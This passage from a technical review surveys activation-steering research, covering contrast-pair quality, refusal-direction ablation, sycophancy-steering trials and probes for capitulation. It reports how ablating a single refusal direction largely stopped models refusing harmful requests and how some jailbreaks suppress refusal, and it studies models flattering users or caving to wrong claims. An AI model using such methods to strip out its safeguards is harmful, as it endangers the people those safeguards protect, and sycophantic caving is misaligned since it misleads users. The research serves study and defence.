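If steering fails because of the contrast pairs, better prompts should produce better vectors. Braun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with seven types of prompt. The simplest appends one of the two answers to the question. Others add an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both. For each of the 36 behaviours, they built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions.

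All seven prompt types increased m on average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, 29–43% of test answers moved in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. In Braun's thesis, the six most steerable behaviours had average gains of 2.1 to 3.2 logits, and 9.5–22.5% of their answers moved in the wrong direction. For the six least steerable, about half of the answers did, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

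A vector with no systematic effect would also move about half of the answers the wrong way, so the worst cases look more like steering that does nothing than steering that backfires. The 29–43% includes reversals as small as 0.01 logits, so the share of questions on which the model switched to the worse answer could be much smaller.

The seven prompt types produced quite different vectors. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Even so, a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others.

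Braun concludes that better training data can't fix the unreliability, but the results for individual questions complicate this. Two vectors for the same behaviour often worked on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types their effects were negatively correlated. The choice of vector therefore partly determines whether a particular answer moves the right way.

### Two predictors of success

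Both of the predictors that Braun and colleagues found can be computed before any steering. One is how well the individual contrast pairs agree on a direction. If Δᵢ is the activation difference in pair i and s is the mean of these differences, which is also the steering vector, then

agreement = average over i of (Δᵢ·s) / (|Δᵢ| |s|)

Agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. It can't be recovered from the vector alone. Suppose one behaviour has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 4) and (2, −4). The steering vector is (2, 0) for both, but the agreement is 0.89 for the first behaviour and 0.45 for the second.

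When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about equally for both groups. This suggests that the main problem in these datasets was inconsistent direction, rather than some inputs needing stronger steering than others.

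The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two classes. After projecting each activation onto the vector, one computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of activations with and without the behaviour, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the means are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.25, then d′ = 8 and the classes hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is only 1. If the positions follow a bell curve, about 31% of each class then lies closer to the other class's mean.

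Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals. Low values of either measure could serve as an easily computed warning that a vector is likely to fail. But both measures may only reflect how well organised the representation is, in which case raising them artificially would not help.

In one of the prompt experiments, the contrast pairs included instructions, and their differences agreed so closely that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as the full set. These vectors still steered no better than the others. All the test questions used the plain format, which may have put these vectors at a slight disadvantage, but the result still shows that agreement is a poor guide for choosing between types of prompt.

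The thesis also reports that other linear directions separated the two classes without overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers that produced those directions were fitted to the same 1,000 activations that the plots show. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some plane will almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

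The choice of examples can also matter when the type of prompt stays the same. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports vectors built from 128 examples of each kind, selected by scores that estimate whether an example was in the training data of Tülu 3 8B. In that model, these vectors beat vectors from random examples by only 0.009 to 0.014 on the paper's steerability score. In Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained on these data, vectors from the same selections scored 0.058 to 0.454 lower than vectors from random examples. The paper links the lower scores to weaker separation between the two classes, which is consistent with the results for d′.

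### Why refusal works so well

Refusal is the best-known success of the mean-difference method. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and every template token between the request and the reply. From these candidate vectors, they chose the one that best prevented refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

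Ablating this direction at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers checked the models' free-text responses, which were up to 512 tokens long, for typical refusal phrases and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content.

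The side effects were small. Building the ablation into the weights changed the MMLU score of the largest model in each family by at most 1.4 points. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models, possibly because some TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Even here, removal depended on the system prompt in the Llama 2 models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models complied about equally often with and without a system prompt.

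Unlike the less successful experiments, this one contrasted requests that call for a refusal with requests that don't, and the researchers read the activations before the model began to answer. Panickssery and colleagues had instead contrasted two answer letters. Arditi and colleagues report that the vector from that contrast changed refusals in multiple-choice questions but not in longer text. Whether a behaviour seems steerable can therefore depend on the contrast used.

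Arditi and colleagues also used a different intervention, removing refusal mainly by projection ablation rather than by adding a fixed vector. Their measurements on ordinary text suggest that ablation disturbs a model less. Their refusal result is therefore stronger evidence for the mean-difference direction than for additive steering as a way to remove a behaviour.

The most important difference is probably what the model has to do once steering has removed the behaviour. After refusal is removed, the model can work out its reply from the request, which is still in the prompt. But a model that has stopped deferring to a user still needs the right answer to that particular question, which the user's pressure may have overwritten.

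*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of the 11 directions still led to a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, while ablation left other components of refusal in place.

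*Minionese* (2026) describes work in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the request and a separate refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A single direction can evidently control a behaviour without being the only way the model represents it.

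### A bad vector or a limit of the method

When a mean-difference vector fails, a better vector may still exist. Researchers can check by freezing the model and adjusting the vector by gradient descent to make the desired output as likely as possible. If the optimised vector works, the averaging was the problem. If it also fails, the problem is more likely to be the use of a fixed vector.

Nwadike and colleagues included this control in their study of a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. They compared the model's answers to the same 256 test puzzles with and without steering. The unsteered model solves about 71% of puzzles, leaving roughly 74 wrong answers to correct. In the best results from steering attention heads, the mean-difference vectors corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and the optimised vectors corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Probe weights applied to all 22 available heads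 corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

The vectors did change the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked. Steering at more points in a solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

This makes poor averaging a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The vector was optimised to make the right final answer more likely after working that the model had already written, whereas in the test the model wrote new working while steered. With 256 puzzles, the test could also have missed a small benefit.

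The same kind of control gave a different result for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of optimised directions that removed more refusals than the mean difference did, so averaging had missed directions that work better. We can't tell from the study by Braun and colleagues whether this is also true of its 36 behaviours, because all seven of its constructions were mean differences.

### Newer models and free text

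Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure a small change on thousands of inputs, but people mostly use language models to write free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) tested steering on both multiple-choice questions and free text, in a replication of the original study by Panickssery and colleagues. It covered the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Most of these models are newer than those in earlier trials, but none is larger than 8 billion parameters.

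Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.5 points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Three kinds of control vector had almost no average effect: random directions of equal length, vectors from pairs with randomly swapped labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average effect is therefore repeatable and specific to the real vector.

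Side effects were harder to control. Raj looked for steering strengths that would lower scores by at most 3 points on each of three general benchmarks, including MMLU. Of the 55 settings found, 40 still met this limit and had the intended effect on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did, though some may have failed because the samples were too small to confirm such a small loss. The settings with the 3-point limit also reduced accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used to choose them. That test used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

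For free text, Raj applied the same settings to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model that didn't know which responses came from a steered model scored each one from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

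Steering increased and decreased sycophancy as intended, but more than half of the original score remained after steering against it. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. In Llama 3.1, steering also caused some responses to run on without ending, which a test with two possible answers can't reveal.

The free-text results come from few prompts, and Raj did not check the judge against human ratings. There is even less evidence for larger models. The refusal experiments used models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the correlations by Tan and colleagues covered models with up to 70 billion, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

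## Steering trials on sycophancy

Several teams have reduced sycophancy by adding a single vector to a model's activations, in one case by 71 percentage points. Their tests range from exam questions with a misleading expert to questions of taste. Only some of the tests measure whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

### Reductions of up to 71 points

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, obtained the largest reductions. They gave five models with about 8 billion parameters MMLU questions in which one or two invented experts endorse a wrong answer. One prompt, for example, introduces a Stanford professor and then states that the correct answer is A. They tested each model on six versions of the prompt, which differ in the number of experts and the order of the text, for a total of 30 settings.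 Each setting pairs 285 questions with each of their three wrong answers, which gives 855 cases. A response is sycophantic if the model picks the wrong answer the experts endorsed.

To build the vector, they used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token of a prompt contributed to the model's answer. For up to 50 sycophantic responses in each setting, they recorded the activation at the last position before and after replacing the five most influential prompt tokens with padding. The vector is the average activation with those tokens minus the average without them. They added it to the activation at a late layer and rescaled the result to the activation's original length.

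Sycophancy fell in all 30 settings. In Llama 3 8B Instruct with two experts, it fell from 96.1% to 25.1%. The smallest reduction was in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from 50.4% to 43.5%. About a dozen settings ended between 24% and 30%, and the others between 31% and 64%.

The cluster near 25% may not be a good sign. Suppose that a steered model's answer no longer depends on the expert at all. Each question that it gets wrong then matches the expert's claim in exactly one of the three cases, so the measured sycophancy rate is

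(1 − accuracy) / 3

A model that ignored the expert and answered 65% of the questions correctly would score about 12%. It would score 25% only if its accuracy were 25%, the same as guessing among four options. A model that always gave the same letter would also score about 25%. Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy after steering, so their best results could reflect less deference, a reduced ability to answer the questions, or both.

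Some evidence suggests that steering did more than damage the models. On the 72 cases that the researchers used to choose the layer and strength, the best rates for the five models ranged from 13.3% to 25.0%. These rates are probably too optimistic, because each is the lowest of 20 combinations on a small sample. The 72 cases and the responses used to build the vectors also came from the test questions.

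The sign of the vector is also puzzling. The vector represents the influence of the tokens behind a sycophantic answer, so one would expect subtracting it to help, but the published formula adds it. The formula may contain an error, or any sufficiently large disturbance may break the link between the expert's claim and the answer. A random-direction control would help distinguish these explanations.

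### Vectors from roles instead of sycophancy

A vector built without examples of sycophancy can still reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared persona vectors from a public library of roles with a targeted mean-difference vector built from about 2,000 opinion questions. Each persona vector is the model's average activation while it plays a role, such as a judge, minus its average activation as an ordinary assistant.

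They tested both kinds on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states a view. Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders. They mainly measured the log-odds of the answer that agrees with the user, and also counted how often the model chose it. Without steering, Gemma chose that answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

| Vector | Gemma: log-odds | Gemma: rate (points) | Qwen: log-odds | Qwen: rate (points) |
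|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted at sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in log-odds on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. For the model's actual choices, the figures were 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The two measures differ most for the Judge vector on Qwen, which cut the average log-odds from 3.0 to 1.3 but lowered the rate of agreement by only 4.4 points. If a model strongly prefers the agreeing answer, steering can greatly weaken that preference without changing which answer it chooses.

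Random vectors also affected Qwen. At the same strength and sign as the targeted vector, they lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.10, more than half of the targeted vector's effect, but lowered the rate by only 5.3 points. So part of the targeted vector's effect on Qwen may have little to do with sycophancy.

The role vectors were almost at right angles to the targeted vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value, so several quite different directions can reduce agreement with the user. A role's name doesn't reliably indicate whether to steer towards it or away from it. For two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, steering towards the role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from it reduced sycophancy in Qwen.

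Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. The correct fact appeared in all 16 responses without steering, and again in all 16 with each of the Skeptic, Judge and targeted vectors. Three of the Devil's Advocate responses were unclear. The AI grader checked for the correct fact, not for agreement, so a response that opened by disagreeing with a true claim could still pass. The test therefore doesn't show that the model still agreed with users who stated true claims.

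### Separating sycophantic from genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether steering can reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing agreement with users who are right. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They classed a response as sycophantic agreement if the model repeated a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and as genuine agreement if it repeated a correct one. They also studied exaggerated praise of the user. For each of the three behaviours, they computed a mean-difference vector by contrasting examples of it with all the other examples.

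The vector for sycophantic agreement had much more effect on its target than on the other two behaviours. The figures below are absolute changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers at which the researchers tried the vector:

| Model | Change in sycophantic agreement | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 0.6 |

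The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues called steering selective at a layer if it changed the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The vector was selective at 54% of layers in Qwen3-30B, 41% in Llama 3.1 8B and 25% in Qwen3-4B. It remained selective in Qwen3-30B after they removed the directions for genuine agreement and praise.

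Steering mainly increased sycophancy in these trials. The model could answer the questions, so it almost never agreed with a false claim before steering, and there was little sycophancy to reduce. The paper's claim that sycophantic agreement can be reduced without harming genuine agreement therefore rests partly on the assumption that a vector works equally well in reverse.

Two harder tests only partly fill this gap. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B questions about popular misconceptions without first checking that it knew the answers, and it agreed with false claims in 49.8% of responses. Steering changed this rate 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour, but the model had correctly agreed with true claims in only 6.2% of responses, so genuine agreement could not fall much. In a multi-turn test, the vector again increased sycophancy, making the model give way to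 the user about a quarter of a turn earlier.

### Testing both sides of a topic

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tried to suppress sycophancy in a model that was already very agreeable. In a dual-stance evaluation, the user makes a claim in one conversation and the opposite claim in another, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Each time, the model has to say whether it agrees.

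This design can distinguish three outcomes. A vector specific to sycophancy would reduce agreement only where the model was deferring to the user. A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "no" would reduce all agreement equally. In an intermediate case, all agreement would fall, but some kinds would fall much further than others.

Buchan wrote statements on both sides of 25 topics, including tastes, contested opinions, common misconceptions and settled facts. Buchan told Llama 3 8B Instruct in the prompt that it was a friend having a casual conversation, then sampled 20 responses to each statement. Buchan classified seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. For instance, it usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats.

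Even before steering, testing both a claim and its opposite matters because a stable preference can look like sycophancy when only one side is tested. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the opposite claim, so it had a stable preference.

The steering vector was the mean activation before disagreement minus the mean before agreement, at layer 8 of 32. Adding it at a strength of 2 produced the following results:

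| Statements | Agreement before steering | Relative fall after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True statements of settled fact | 95.7% | 14.3% |
| False statements of settled fact | below 6% | none |

The vector also made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, so it is not specific to sycophancy. But it suppresses some kinds of agreement more than others. The first two rows start from similar rates, so their starting rates can't explain the large difference between them. Random directions produced a gap of only 7.3 points between the two groups, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

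The loss in the second row appears only when the user says something true and the model should agree. Most sycophancy tests would miss it because they use only false statements or opinions. The model rejected nearly all of the false statements before steering, so a general push towards disagreement had no visible effect on them. On the opinion questions, the same push looked like a reduction in sycophancy.

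Steering removed about 83 points of sycophantic agreement and 14 points of correct agreement per statement. It therefore removes more correct agreement than sycophantic agreement if users make more than about six true factual statements for each statement on a sycophantic topic. Losing one correct answer may also be worse than telling both cat owners and dog owners that they are right.

Weaker steering does not solve the problem. At half strength, the model agreed with sycophantic statements 33% of the time, compared with 9% at full strength. It agreed with true statements 78% of the time, compared with 72% at full strength, so much of the loss in agreement with true statements had already occurred at half strength. At twice the full strength, many responses no longer made sense.

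The effect was predictable, however. Buchan scored each topic by the lower of the model's two agreement rates, so that only topics where it agreed with both sides scored highly. This score correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. One exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model agreed with the two sides 73% and 87% of the time. The score predicted a fall of 72%, but agreement fell by only 24%.

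When Buchan removed the casual-friend framing from the prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 then reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of only 3% under the friendly prompt. Leaving the vector on permanently would therefore have done the most harm under the prompt that produced almost no sycophancy.

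In Mistral 7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. This change was too small for Buchan to test its specificity, so the detailed results come from one model.

Buchan also compared the activations behind sycophantic and factual agreement by finding the directions in which each group of activations varied most. The two sets of directions overlapped by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations, so the model seems to represent the two kinds of agreement differently. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both sets, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so steering with it could not exploit this difference.

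One possible explanation is that the two kinds of agreement respond differently as the model writes its answer. Another is that individual attention heads carry the distinction and the residual stream dilutes it. Some of the measured difference may also reflect the subject matter, since one group contains mostly matters of taste and the other settled facts.

The way Buchan built the vector may also explain part of the harm. Buchan read each activation before the model answered, and repeated answers to a prompt differed only through random sampling, so the same prompt gives the same activation whether the model then agrees or disagrees. The disagreeing group consists largely of statements that the model usually rejects, including the false ones, so the vector may partly represent "this statement is false". Adding it would then weaken agreement with true statements.

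### Why the two studies disagree

Buchan and Vennemeyer et al. both used mean differences, but they compared different groups. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents agreement and the second represents deference to a wrong user. Disagreement is then at (0, 0), genuine agreement at (1, 0) and sycophantic agreement at (1, 1).

With equal numbers of genuine and sycophantic agreement examples, the mean difference between agreement and disagreement is (1, 0.5). Subtracting this from genuine agreement gives (0, −0.5), which removes all of the agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead compared sycophantic agreement with everything else. If half of the other examples are genuine agreement and half are disagreement, their vector is (1, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 1), and subtracting it from genuine agreement leaves half of the agreement in place. A direct contrast between the two kinds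 of agreement would give (0, 1), and subtracting that would leave all of the agreement in place.

Better labels can help only at layers where the model already represents the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine similarity of about 0.99). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and steering began to have selective effects around layer 20. Buchan steered at layer 8, where a vector may have had little chance of separating the two. But the vector was also unspecific at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24, so steering at a later layer would not have been enough.

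The studies also measured different things. Buchan used steering to reduce agreement on matters of taste from a baseline of 93%, while Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly used it to increase agreement with errors from a baseline near zero. A little steering may be enough to change whether a model agrees that tea is better than coffee, because its preference may be weak, whereas making it repeat a false sum requires overriding the correct answer the model would otherwise give.

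The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a vector can reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing genuine agreement if it is built by contrasting the two and applied at a layer where the model separates them. Nobody has yet shown this for a model that starts out highly sycophantic and also often agrees with users when they are right.

### Caving and correction move together

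Steering against sycophancy should still let a model agree with true statements and correct its wrong answers when challenged. As described earlier, the vector Lee used on Qwen3-4B stopped the model from caving but also almost stopped it from correcting its wrong answers, so accuracy stayed flat.

Applying the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − a)c − ak, to 1,000 questions shows why. With a at about 0.66, there are about 660 right answers that the model could drop and 340 wrong ones that it could repair:

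| Per 1,000 questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped | 660 × 0.061 = 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 340 × 0.138 = 47 | 340 × 0.015 = 5 |
| Net change in right answers | +7 | +5 |

Steering saved 40 right answers and lost 42 repairs. In general, it improves accuracy after a challenge only if

(fall in correction rate) / (fall in cave rate) < a / (1 − a)

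The limit is 1.9 for a = 0.66. The correction rate fell by 12.3 points and the cave rate by 6.1, a ratio of 2.0, so the vector was almost exactly at the break-even point.

The same vector could look better on easier questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 86% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were right, which raises the limit to about 6. If steering changed the two rates by the same amounts there, it would raise accuracy by about 3.5 points. Whether a vector helps therefore depends partly on how often the model's first answers were right, even if the vector changes the model's behaviour in the same way.

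Lee tried two ways to separate caving from correction. One removed the component that the vector shared with a similar direction for wrong answers, and the other added a direction for changing wrong answers. Both produced the same trade-off. Applying the vector only when the first answer was probably right helped little.

These results are limited because Lee started the model's reply with "The answer is (", which forced it to name a letter immediately. When the unsteered model could reason first, it caved on 13.6% of its right answers, but a challenge still raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. If steering again removed all of the caving and 89% of the corrections, that gain would shrink to 1.6 points.

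The same proportions might not hold when the model can finish its reasoning. Lee found that caving and correction shared an internal signal when replies were cut short, but not when the model could finish reasoning. A vector might then separate them better, or it might have less effect on either. Lee's trial on Qwen3-4B doesn't show which would happen, because the steered model had no chance to reason.

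Two other models gave weaker results. In Qwen3-8B, the vector lowered caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random vectors also moved caving and correction together. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when its reply began with the fixed opening, but it caved on 19.7% of right answers when it could reply freely. A test using only fixed openings would have missed this caving, so Lee steered the model using free replies of up to 256 tokens on 300 questions. The vector's effect was indistinguishable from a random vector's.

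### Answer letters and free text

The preference for particular answer letters that Tan and colleagues found can also distort tests of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which studies how sycophancy arises during training. They built vectors for SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from 450 opinion questions, and balanced the answer letters as Tan and colleagues had.

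Yang and colleagues then steered the models on 300 new questions and measured the average probability of the agreeing answer. In the layers where steering had the strongest effect, sycophancy often fell sharply whether they added or subtracted the vector. They traced this mostly to a letter effect. Strong positive steering also made the models answer "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the statement and the sycophantic answer was therefore "Disagree".

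A short calculation shows how balanced questions can still mislead. Suppose a model chooses the agreeing answer with a probability of 0.80 on every question, and a vector does nothing except push the log-odds by 3 towards one letter:

| Steering | Agreeing answer is A | Agreeing answer is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 units towards A | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 3 units towards B | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

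The average falls by 22 points in both steering directions, although the vector has nothing to do with sycophancy. This happens because the probability has little room to rise above 0.80 on half of the questions but plenty of room to fall on the other half. In log-odds, the average falls by about 1.1. At their chosen layers, Yang and colleagues measured largest reductions of 0.8 to 1.3 in models with starting probabilities of 0.79 to 0.83, so a pure letter effect could be large enough to produce those reductions.

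A better measure is the change in log-odds on each question, averaged across questions. In the example, the changes are +3 and −3, which average to zero. Kelkar and colleagues averaged this way and showed every question with its answers in both orders, so a constant push towards one letter could not have produced their main result. Gemma's results would otherwise have been hard to interpret, because the model chose option A 93% of the time.

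Free-text tests avoid answer letters but have other problems. Yang and colleagues wrote 20 prompts in which a user seeks approval for a doubtful belief, poor work or an unwise plan. In one, the user has stopped backing up a thesis stored on a nine-year-old laptop. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence.

The multiple-choice results did not predict these scores well. Steering at some layers could both raise and lower sycophancy in the multiple-choice test, but in the two larger models it had little effect on free text. Layer 15 had the largest effect on free text in all three models, whereas the multiple-choice test had selected layer 13 for OLMo 3 and layer 12 for Tülu 3. Choosing a vector by its multiple-choice score may therefore give the wrong layer for a chat assistant.

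Free text can also be hard to judge. In the study by Kelkar and colleagues, a keyword count marked only 9 of the targeted vector's 16 responses as correct, partly because it misclassified a clear statement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. A later review found all 16 correct.

### Reversing a vector that induces sycophancy

If adding a vector makes a model more sycophantic, subtracting it should make the model less so. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in assistants that store notes about the user. These notes can contain false beliefs, which a model may repeat instead of relying on the evidence.

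The researchers built a vector for each of four models from 100 pairs of answers, in which one answer endorsed a user's false belief and the other corrected it. They added the vector around layer 20 at ten strengths, three of them negative, and combined steering with five ways of handling the notes. The benchmark had 1,550 questions, and three language models judged the responses.

On the first 60 questions about objective facts, strong positive steering at layer 20 raised sycophancy by 18 points in Qwen2.5 7B, 38 in Phi-3.5 Mini and 21 in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at any layer changed it by no more than 6 points.

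Reversing the vectors did not reliably suppress sycophancy. Of 600 comparisons between negative steering and no steering, none showed a significant reduction after correction for the number of tests, and two showed significant increases. The most promising case was Llama 3.1 8B with a filter on its stored notes, where sycophancy fell from 35.8% to 31.3%. The p-values for this change ranged from 0.08 to 0.63, depending on the judge.

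These results don't prove that negative steering has no effect. Each comparison used only 50 questions per task, and correcting for hundreds of tests makes modest effects hard to detect. The judges also disagreed widely. For one set of responses from Phi-3.5 Mini, one judge called 6.7% sycophantic and another 35.3%.

Steering at other layers did not help. Reversing the vector at full strength did not reduce sycophancy at any layer where Qwen, Phi or Mistral still produced readable text. Sycophancy appeared to fall in Llama at layers 18 to 24, but 5–47% of those responses were degenerate and only 3–15% were accurate. A judge can score a degenerate response as less sycophantic because it no longer endorses the user's belief.

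The two directions can differ because a vector that causes sycophancy when added may not be what causes the model's own sycophancy. The vectors here contrast endorsing a belief with correcting it. When a stored note conflicts with the evidence, the model may instead be treating the note as evidence, and a vector for endorsing beliefs might not affect that. Without a filter, three of the four models were misled at least 96% of the time on questions of this kind.

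The starting point matters too. Yang and colleagues also steered in both directions, at equal strengths, and obtained these scores on their 20 free-text prompts:

| Model | Score without steering | Change when steering away | Change when steering towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | −6.2 | +26.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | −11.0 | +0.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | −5.2 | +20.2 |

In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, steering removed about a quarter of the existing sycophancy and added roughly a quarter to a third of the possible increase. Measured in points, inducing sycophancy seems about four times as easy as suppressing it, but the scores had more room to rise (almost 80 points) than to fall (about 22). With 20 prompts, neither model's reduction was clearly different from zero, although OLMo 3's was.

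Steering can have asymmetric effects even when the score has room to move in both directions. Gemma agreed with the user on 59.7% of the questions in the study by Kelkar and colleagues. Steering it towards the Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate lowered the log-odds of agreement by 0.52 to 0.71, but steering it towards the Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator changed them by at most 0.10.

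## Probing studies of capitulation

Steering against caving, which some papers call capitulation, assumes that a direction in the model's activations separates the cases where the model caves from those where it keeps its answer. Researchers can look for this direction with a probe before steering, and their results range from barely better than guessing to almost perfect.

A good probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes three properties. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on new data similar to the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the inputs that determine the feature. It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction changes the output the way a real change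 in the input would. Caving can be weakly decodable without being strongly decodable or steerable.

### A direction that fails on new questions

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a caving direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the four kinds of challenge described earlier. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its second answer. For each question, they took the difference in activations between cases where the model caved and cases where it held its answer, then averaged these differences over questions to get the direction. They scored each case by its projection onto this direction.

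In a pilot with 26 caved and 26 held cases from 13 questions, the direction for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.81, and the score was about equally high at every layer. On questions not used to find the direction, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

The high score came from testing the direction on the same cases that defined it. With one caved case and one held case, the mean difference is just the vector from one point to the other. Projecting onto it always ranks the caved case higher, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. With n cases of each kind, the effect is weaker but doesn't disappear. Suppose the activations are pure noise, spread evenly over d independent dimensions with a variance of 1 in each:

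1. Each caved case makes up 1/n of the caved average, so the direction contains a small copy of that case.
2. This copy adds about d/n to the case's own score. For a held case, the same effect subtracts about d/n.
3. The other cases add random noise with a standard deviation of about √(2d/n).
4. The groups therefore differ by about 2d/n, which gives an AUROC of about Φ(√(d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
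5. The direction contains no copy of a new case, so the expected AUROC on new cases is 0.5.

With Qwen's 1,536 dimensions and n = 26, the formula predicts a perfect score from meaningless labels. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the false signal is weaker. It should also shrink as the dataset grows. When Aamir and Bin Adil increased their dataset from 52 cases to 355, the AUROC on the cases used to find the direction fell from 0.79 to 0.62 at their chosen layer. Pure noise with about 17 effective dimensions would produce the same fall, but this check is rough because the cases are not independent.

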